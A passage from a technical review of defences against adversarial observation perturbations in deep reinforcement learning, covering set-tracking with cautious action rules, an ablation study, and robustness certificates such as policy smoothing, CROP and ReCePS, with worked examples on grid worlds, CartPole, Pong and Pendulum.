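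Exact sets are impractical in large environments, so Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent network to generate a group of likely states. They tested it in a continuous grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Under a gradient attack with a budget of 0.5, the full method scored 176. The worst-case rule without history scored −71, and an ordinary DQN policy with a single estimated state scored 45.7. Each score is an average over only ten episodes, and the DQN policy's score has a standard deviation of 134, but the full method's lead is large.

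The Atari version replaces the recurrent network with a diffusion model that cleans each frame without using earlier ones. In Pong, under the PA-AD attack with a budget of 15/255, the diffusion model alone scored 18.8 and the full method 19.3, while the worst-case rule alone lost every point. The perturbed frames look unlike any the game produces, so the model can recognise and repair them. In the grid world, most false positions are also valid positions, so only past observations can rule them out.

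### Training or the test-time rule

The method changes both the training and the rule for choosing actions, so its success does not show which change matters. In November 2026, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng separated the effects of the two changes in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They trained a comparison agent, PB-GT, that collects data under attack with the cautious rule but learns from the ordinary target. They then tested both agents' Q-functions with the cautious rule and with the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value at the reported state.

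The first task is a 5 by 5 grid. The agent loses a point for each step, gains 10 for reaching gold and loses 10 for reaching a bomb. Either one ends the episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps. The attacker can report the true cell or one next to it. The table gives means over 500 training runs. "Matched" attackers trained against the same kind of Q-function and rule, and "worst" is each run's lowest return over 21 learned attackers and the case without an attack.

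| Q-function | Rule | No attack | Matched attackers | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |

Switching from the greedy to the cautious rule improved the worst return in 90% of runs with the pessimistic Q-function and in 76% with the PB-GT one. With the cautious rule, pessimistic training improved the worst return in 65% of runs, and by a smaller amount. Training on attacked data with the ordinary target had little effect, since PB-GT with the greedy rule performed about as well as the ordinary agent.

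The attacker's knowledge also mattered. The matched attackers for the cautious rows could see the agent's set of possible states, and they reduced the pessimistic agent to −435. Attackers that saw only the true cell reduced it to −159, so testing with those alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

The cautious rule made performance much worse when there was no attack. In 70% of these episodes, the pessimistic agent used all 1,000 steps without reaching the gold or the bomb. Its set still held 3.6 cells on average, and with the bomb close by, no route looked safe from all of them. Under attack, the set shrank to 2.5 cells because false readings ruled out more cells, as in the MountainCar example. In more than half of the runs, the pessimistic agent's lowest return came from episodes without an attack. On these figures, its average return would exceed the ordinary agent's only if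 attacks affected more than about three quarters of all episodes.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that an error of one cell is simply too large for such a small map. Their continuous version of the grid, where the budget is half the length of a step, is consistent with this. There, the set is a box calculated from the true dynamics, and the agent checks nine points in it. These are means over ten runs:

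| Agent | No attack | Gradient attack | Matched search | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.08 | 4.06 | −20.75 | −18.12 |
| Set-tracking | 3.67 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| Cautious, without history | −0.55 | −2.86 | −26.02 | −28.22 |

The gradient attack would have made the ordinary agent look completely robust. The matched search revealed the agent's weakness by trying 32 false readings at each step and keeping the one that led to the worst action under the agent's own rule. An agent that was cautious but did not use past observations did worse than one with no defence, because it had to consider every state near the reading.

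Five of the ten runs also compared the cautious and greedy rules on the same Q-functions. Pessimistic training added no measurable benefit in this comparison. Under the matched search, the pessimistic Q-function scored 0.82 with the cautious rule and −15.44 with the greedy rule, while the PB-GT Q-function scored 1.86 and −17.01, respectively.

CartPole gives the clearest evidence for the test-time rule, because one comparison involves no retraining. The budget is 0.05 in the raw units of each reading, and the search again tries 32 false readings per step.

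| Q-function and rule | No errors | Random noise | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, greedy | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Ordinary, cautious with tracked set | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Pessimistic, cautious with tracked set | 500 | 484 | 459 |
| PB-GT, greedy | 418 | 131 | 134 |

An ordinary Q-function with the cautious rule kept the full return, slightly more than the agent with pessimistic training. There were only five runs, and in one the pessimistic agent did worse than the ordinary one under both kinds of error. The learned attackers were also weak. In four of the five runs, an attacker trained on the ordinary reward never ended an episode against the pessimistic agent, so surviving that attacker is weak evidence of robustness.

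The cautious rule's protection disappears at larger budgets. Venkatesh and colleagues added constant offsets to the pole's angle and angular velocity, and recorded the worst return across nine combinations. In two runs with the ordinary Q-function, the cautious rule kept the full return of 500 at a budget of 0.05, but its return fell to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15. A five-run test at 0.05 gave an average return of 429, compared with 179 for the greedy rule.

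Past observations were especially useful when some sensors stayed correct. When only the cart's position and the pole's angle had errors, the range of possible positions shrank from 0.10 to 0.009 on average. The agent again kept 500 points under both random noise and the search.

### What the method requires

These results depend on an exact model of the dynamics. When Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the calculated box on CartPole with a learned recurrent belief, the cautious agent scored 132 without errors and 11 against its matched attacker. A model of a real robot is never exact, so the designer would have to enlarge the set at each step to keep the true state inside, which would make the agent more cautious.

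Searching the set also takes time. Each decision took 6.8 times as long as with the greedy rule on the small grid, 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long on CartPole. A CartPole decision took only 1.1 milliseconds, but the agent checked only 16 points, using two values for each of the four readings. The same scheme would need 131,072 points for HalfCheetah's 17 readings. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the cautious rule only when the set is large or the best actions have similar values, which would save time and might also reduce the losses when there is no attack.

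All the set-tracking experiments use a small set of discrete actions. Sun and Zheng leave policy-based methods, which most continuous-control work uses, to future research. The denoisers that handle continuous actions choose one estimate of the state, so they give up the worst-case rule that provided most of the protection in the November study. Pendulum would be a manageable environment for combining the two approaches because its state is only an angle and a velocity. Checking 41 torques against 25 possible states would take 1,025 Q-function evaluations per step, which can run as a single batch.

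## Guarantees on actions and on total reward

An attack gives only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return, whereas a certificate proves a lower bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget.

### Actions, Q-values and returns

Published certificates make one of three claims:

- The policy chooses the same action for every permitted reading.
- The estimated Q-value of the chosen action stays above a known number, whichever permitted error is present.
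- The expected return of the whole episode, or the chance of reaching a given return, stays above a known number.

If every step's action is certified not to change, the return is guaranteed too, because the attacked episode is identical to the nominal one. This argument fails if even one step is uncertified. For example, the MountainCar policy that always pushes in the direction of motion has no certificate at the first step, because the car starts at rest and the smallest velocity error can change the action, although one wrong push would reduce the return very little.

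A bound on the Q-value can hold even when the return is very low, because the Q-value is the expected return if all readings from the next step onward are correct. In the earlier robot example, the ledge has a value of 9, but a second false reading there lowers the return to −10.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Lütjens and colleagues leave training unchanged and bound the Q-values while the agent runs. For each observation, their method uses linear bounds, like those in some training methods, to find a linear function A·s + c for each action. This function never exceeds the trained DQN's Q-value for that action at any permitted true state s. The agent then takes the action whose function has the highest minimum over those states.

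The minimum has a closed form,

$$Q_L=A\cdot\hat s+c-\lVert\varepsilon\circ A\rVert_q ,$$

where ŝ is the reading, ε∘A multiplies each slope by that reading's budget, and q is the dual of the attacker's norm.

Suppose a robot passes a pedestrian whose reported position may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres along each axis. The linear function for going straight is 0.90 at the reported position, with slopes of 1.5 and 0.5 per metre, so its minimum is 0.90 − 0.2 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. The function for swerving is 0.80 at the same position, with slopes of 0.3 and 0.2 per metre, so its minimum is 0.70. The robot swerves because swerving has the higher minimum.

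In the pedestrian simulation, the robot had 11 possible headings, and either uniform noise or a gradient attack shifted the other agent's reported position. Collisions became rarer as Lütjens and colleagues increased the budget used by the defence. The method also made a CartPole policy more robust. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) extended the tests to Pong in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the method does more than enlarge the obstacle, because the Q-values also reflect how the pedestrian is likely to move.

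The guarantee covers only the network's estimate, so if the network overestimates a heading's value by 0.3, the proved bound can also be 0.3 too high. The rule also ignores past observations, as did the cautious rule that performed worse than no defence in the continuous grid world of Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues certify the return itself. Their method, *policy smoothing*, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy acts on it. The designer runs this noisy policy many times without an attacker and measures the probability p that the return reaches some threshold. Against any attacker whose errors have a total Euclidean length of at most B over the episode, the probability of reaching the same threshold is at least

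$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The added noise hides small errors. If the noisy readings look much the same with and without an attack, the outcomes can't differ much either.

With p = 0.9 and B/σ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability is Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 0.78. An error of length 0.05 at each of 200 steps uses a budget of 0.71, as in the earlier Pendulum example. At σ = 0.2, B/σ is 3.54 and the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.01.

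| Success without attack, p | B/σ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The last row gives the strongest guarantee that 10,000 test episodes can establish with 95% confidence, even if all of them succeed. This guarantee drops to one half at B/σ = 3.43. Running more episodes improves it only slowly, so a much larger budget B requires more noise, and the policy must still work under that noise.

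When the return can take many values, the designer applies the theorem at each threshold and adds up the results. In CartPole, a policy earns one point per step, so its expected return is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each step. If a policy survives all 200 steps in 99% of noisy episodes, an attacker with B = σ cannot push the expected return below about 182.

### Why an adaptive attacker needs a new proof

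The original smoothing proof, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published for image classifiers in 2019, compares two Gaussian distributions of noisy inputs, one centred on the true image and the other on the perturbed image. The distributions have the same round shape and differ only by a fixed shift.

During an episode, the attacker can adapt each shift to the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the first action reveals whether the noise raised or lowered the first reading. The attacker can then add 0.1 to the second reading if the noise raised the first, or subtract 0.1 if the noise lowered it. The second shift now depends on the first noise draw, so the pairs of noisy readings no longer form a round cloud with a fixed shift.

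Kumar and colleagues' proof first shows that the attacker gains nothing from random choices, since some fixed set of choices is at least as harmful. It then uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on distinguishing two distributions, to find the outcome rule that a given attack harms most.

The last stage works backward through the episode. Once the history up to a step is known, the attacker's choice at that step is again a fixed shift. For Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, the greatest possible harm depends on the length of the remaining shift, not on its direction or how the attacker divides it between steps. The proof can therefore move the remaining budget one step earlier without changing the worst case. Repeating this puts the whole budget on a single reading at the first step, which leaves a shift of B in one normal distribution.

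Attacking the first reading is the worst case over all conceivable environments, but not necessarily the best strategy in Pendulum or Pong. Kumar and colleagues construct an environment in which the bound is exact. The game lasts one step, and the agent wins only if its noisy first reading is below a cutoff. A better guarantee therefore needs information about the task or the policy beyond p, σ and B.

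### CartPole, MountainCar and Pong

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN policies for CartPole, Pong and the Atari game Freeway, and a DDPG policy for continuous MountainCar. They removed MountainCar's fuel penalty, so an episode scored 1 if the car reached the flag within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. The CartPole and MountainCar policies took the five most recent observations as input. They computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes, which took about two hours for MountainCar.

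On CartPole and on single points of Pong, the guaranteed return of the smoothed policy exceeded the measured return of an ordinary policy under attack with the same budget. Kumar and colleagues do not claim this for MountainCar or Freeway, so the guarantees there are weaker evidence of a practical benefit. An ordinary CartPole policy that took five observations as input was much easier to attack than one that took a single observation. Extra observations can only give the attacker more to change unless training teaches the policy to use its history for correction.

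The attack used for these comparisons used its budget only at steps where a wrong action would lower the Q-value by a set amount. It did far less damage to the smoothed policies than the certificates allow. This could mean the certificates are loose or the attack was weak. The attack searched for errors that worked on average over 128 noise samples, but the agent acts on a single draw that the attacker cannot predict.

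The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. In the worst-case environment behind the theorem, one error can spoil every later reward, but in Pong, losing a point has little effect on the next point. Longer games give the attacker more steps to use the budget on, but do not help the policy tolerate more noise.

### CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both actions and returns for policies based on Q-values. For action certificates, the agent averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best action, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The action cannot change while the L2 error at that step is below

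$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr].$$

In the earlier MountainCar example, the values were −60 for pushing right, −60.5 for coasting and −64 for pushing left. If values range from −90 to −40 and σ = 0.1, the radius is only 0.0013, because coasting is almost as good as pushing right. For pushing left, the formula gives 0.010, so an error of 0.005 could make the car coast but not push left.

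*CROP* uses these radii to certify the return in deterministic environments. Starting from a known state, a search follows every sequence of actions that permitted errors could cause, until the episode ends. The guarantee is the lowest return on any branch. If 30 steps each allow two actions, there are about a billion branches, so the search has to discard branches that cannot go below the lowest return found and reuse results for repeated states.

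Wu and colleagues applied their certificates to nine training methods. RADIAL had the strongest certificates on Freeway, and SA training with output bounds had the strongest on Pong. On Freeway, the guaranteed return often equalled the return under a PGD attack, so in those cases neither the certificate nor the attack could be improved. On Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for small errors.

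*CROP* also contains two bounds that add noise to the whole episode, as policy smoothing does. They permit an L2 error of ε at each of H steps, for a total length of up to ε√H. The first bound subtracts

$$(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}$$

from the mean return under noise, where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With an error of 0.05 over 200 steps and σ = 0.2, it subtracts 2.8 times the entire range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. The second bound concerns percentiles. In the same case, the median return under attack is at least as high as the return that the noisy policy falls below in only about one unattacked episode in 5,000.

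The proofs for *CROP*'s two whole-episode bounds cover only non-adaptive attackers, because they treat the errors as a fixed sequence. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) describes *CROP* as limited to such attackers. But the percentile bound also holds against adaptive attackers, because its formula is the one Kumar and colleagues prove for them, with B = ε√H. The branching search already covers attackers who react to the state, because it follows every action they could cause.

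### From L2 to other kinds of error

An L2 certificate also covers other norms, but the permitted error shrinks. If each of d readings can change by up to ε at each of T steps, the total Euclidean length can reach

$$B=\varepsilon\sqrt{dT}.$$

The table shows the largest per-step error at which a smoothed policy is still guaranteed to succeed at least half the time. The values are calculated for noise with σ = 0.2 on readings scaled from −1 to 1, assuming that all 10,000 noisy test episodes succeeded. The assumption of perfect success is generous, since many policies would fail under so much noise.

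| Task | Readings × steps | L2 error per step | L-infinity error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete | 2 × 200 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 2 × 999 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Pendulum | 3 × 200 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| CartPole | 4 × 500 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 × 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Pong, one point | 7,056 × 100 | 0.069 | 0.0008 |

For Pong, the L-infinity limit is about a tenth of a grey level on an ordinary 8-bit image.

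The L2 column also applies to L0 errors if only one reading changes at each step and the change stays within the same cap. If k readings are corrupted, the cap on each change shrinks by a factor of √k. A sensor that jumps across its whole range changes by 2 in these units, which is ten times σ, so the certificate cannot cover even one step of such a failure.

Q-value bounds offer a more direct certificate against a broken sensor. The designer can give one reading a large budget and the others a budget of zero, repeat the calculation for each reading, and keep the lowest bound for each action. CartPole has four readings, so it needs four calculations if one unknown sensor is faulty and six if two are. The bounds may be very loose when a reading can take any value in its range, and they still apply only to the network's estimate at one step.

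### ReCePS

Mu and colleagues bound the mean return using distributions of whole episodes. With noise added to the observations, episodes follow one distribution without an attack and another with it. The attack budget limits the divergence between the two, which measures how far apart they are. *ReCePS* finds the lowest mean return of any distribution within that limit by solving a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns. It sets the unknowns using an estimate from 1,000 episodes, then computes the final bound at 99% confidence from another 10,000.

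For L2 budgets, Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing, especially on Freeway with large budgets. A stronger theorem can't explain the difference. In a one-step game whose reward falls steadily as the first noisy reading rises, an attack that raises this reading by B lowers the probability of reaching every threshold to Kumar and colleagues' lower bound at once. So no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns can guarantee a higher mean than these bounds imply.

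The gain must come from how the two methods handle a finite number of episodes, or from an error in one of the calculations. The choice of statistical method alone can make a large difference. The general inequality that policy smoothing uses for returns that can take many values lowers every estimated probability by 0.016 at this sample size and confidence level. For a policy that never failed, this gives p = 0.984 and a guarantee of 0.55 at B/σ = 2, while a calculation designed for success rates gives p = 0.9995 and a guarantee of 0.91.

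*ReCePS* also certifies L1 budgets, using the total variation distance between the noisy readings with and without the attack. Its printed formula is incorrect, since it gives a distance of 0.32 even when there is no error. Li and colleagues prove the correct limit, 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. At B/σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.20, so a success rate of 0.9 is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.70. The policy smoothing theorem gives a stronger guarantee of 0.78, and it applies to L1 budgets unchanged because an error's Euclidean length never exceeds its L1 norm.

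The L0 result in *ReCePS* covers attackers who change a limited number of actions, rather than a limited number of readings. It requires the agent to sometimes take a random action instead of its preferred one. For a policy without memory, a certificate against k changed actions should also protect against k false observations, however many readings in each are false, because a false observation can change the preferred action only at its own step. If the policy receives the last five observations, each false one can affect five actions, so protecting against the same number of false observations requires a certificate against five times as many changed actions.

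### Training for a higher certificate

Policy smoothing requires a policy that works under noise, which is usually obtained by adding the same noise during training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) also trains the policy to keep a wide gap between its two highest Q-values. Penalizing a narrow gap in the network that estimates returns would inflate its values, so CAMP trains a reference network in the ordinary way, and a second network is trained to imitate its choice of actions while widening the gap.

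The certificate still comes from policy smoothing, so it depends only on the returns of the noisy policy when it is not under attack. A wider gap raises those returns because noise changes the chosen action less often. When the attack budget is large, a small gain in returns can raise the guarantee substantially. In the table of guarantees, increasing p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the guarantee at B/σ = 2 from 0.24 to 0.63.

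Wang and colleagues found CAMP's largest improvement over training with noise alone on CartPole with five observations. At σ = 0.4 and budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, CAMP certified about twice the return. It also did clearly better on a simulated motorway, but its gains on three Atari games were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long on most tasks. They did not compare CAMP with SA or RADIAL, which might also raise the return under noise.

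CAMP does not make every action secure. Over 10,000 CartPole games, the smallest gap between the two best Q-values was zero with ordinary noise training and at most 0.0002 with CAMP. At some point in those games, the two actions were nearly tied, so a tiny error could have changed the choice.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended the *ReCePS* approach to agents that should avoid occasional disasters. They replace the mean return with the exponential utility

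$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\beta R}\bigr],\qquad \beta<0,$$

where R is the return and a more negative β gives low returns more weight. If a policy earns 10 points in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest, its mean is 9, but at β = −0.6 its utility is only 3.8. An attack with B/σ = 0.5 can reduce the success rate to 0.78 and the utility to 2.5. This calculation needs only the policy smoothing theorem, since that theorem bounds the probability of every return and therefore any score that rises with the return.

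Li and colleagues derive their bound by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this for L1 and L2 budgets, because the worst-case attack uses the whole budget at the first step. For Lp norms with p above 2, the perturbation's Euclidean length can exceed the budget, so the bound needs a further factor that grows with the number of readings and steps. The experiments cover only L1 and L2.

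They also varied β during training on LunarLander, CartPole and a machine-repair task. Moderately cautious policies generally had higher certificates than policies trained on the mean return, particularly at large budgets, but at β = −0.8 the certificates fell again. The repair task suggests why caution can help. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the reported wear is less likely to change the decision. A policy that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

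The results at large budgets are hard to interpret. On LunarLander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1, or 20 times σ. At a budget of five times σ, even 10,000 successes in 10,000 episodes would guarantee a success rate of only 6%, so over most of the tested range a valid certificate can be little better than the lowest possible score. The printed sampling procedure also applies the exponential after every step instead of once to the total. If the code did the same, it computed a different quantity.

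### Which guarantees reach continuous actions

The Q-value method compares a short list of actions, so it does not apply directly to Pendulum, where the motor's torque is continuous. Certifying that the action stays the same is also a problem there, because almost any observation error changes the torque slightly. A Lipschitz bound limits the size of that change but does not by itself bound the return.

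| Method | What it bounds | Permitted error | Actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lütjens and colleagues | Estimated Q-value | Separate budget for each reading, per step | Discrete |
| CROP, radius | Chosen action | L2, per step | Discrete |
| CROP, search | Return in a deterministic environment | L2, per step | Discrete |
| Policy smoothing | Return | L2, per episode | Discrete and continuous |
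| ReCePS | Mean return | L1 or L2, per episode, or number of changed actions | Discrete and continuous |
| Li and colleagues | Exponential utility of the return | L1 or L2, per episode | Discrete |

Policy smoothing works with continuous actions because its theorem depends only on the added noise and the final outcome. For the same reason, the policy can have any structure, including memory. A recurrent policy or denoiser that averages out noise over several observations could work at a larger σ, which would give a larger certificate.

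For Pendulum, the guarantee would still be modest. By a rough calculation, noise with a scaled σ of 0.05 makes the upright rod wobble by about three degrees under the linear policy, which the motor can easily correct. Even if the rod stayed up in all 10,000 test episodes, the theorem would guarantee a success rate of one half only for L-infinity errors up to 3.43 × 0.05/√600 = 0.007 per step. The constant error that makes the rod fall is about 0.05, seven times as large. Part of this gap arises because the theorem must also hold for tasks in which one wrong action ruins the episode, whereas in Pendulum the next correct reading usually lets the motor recover.
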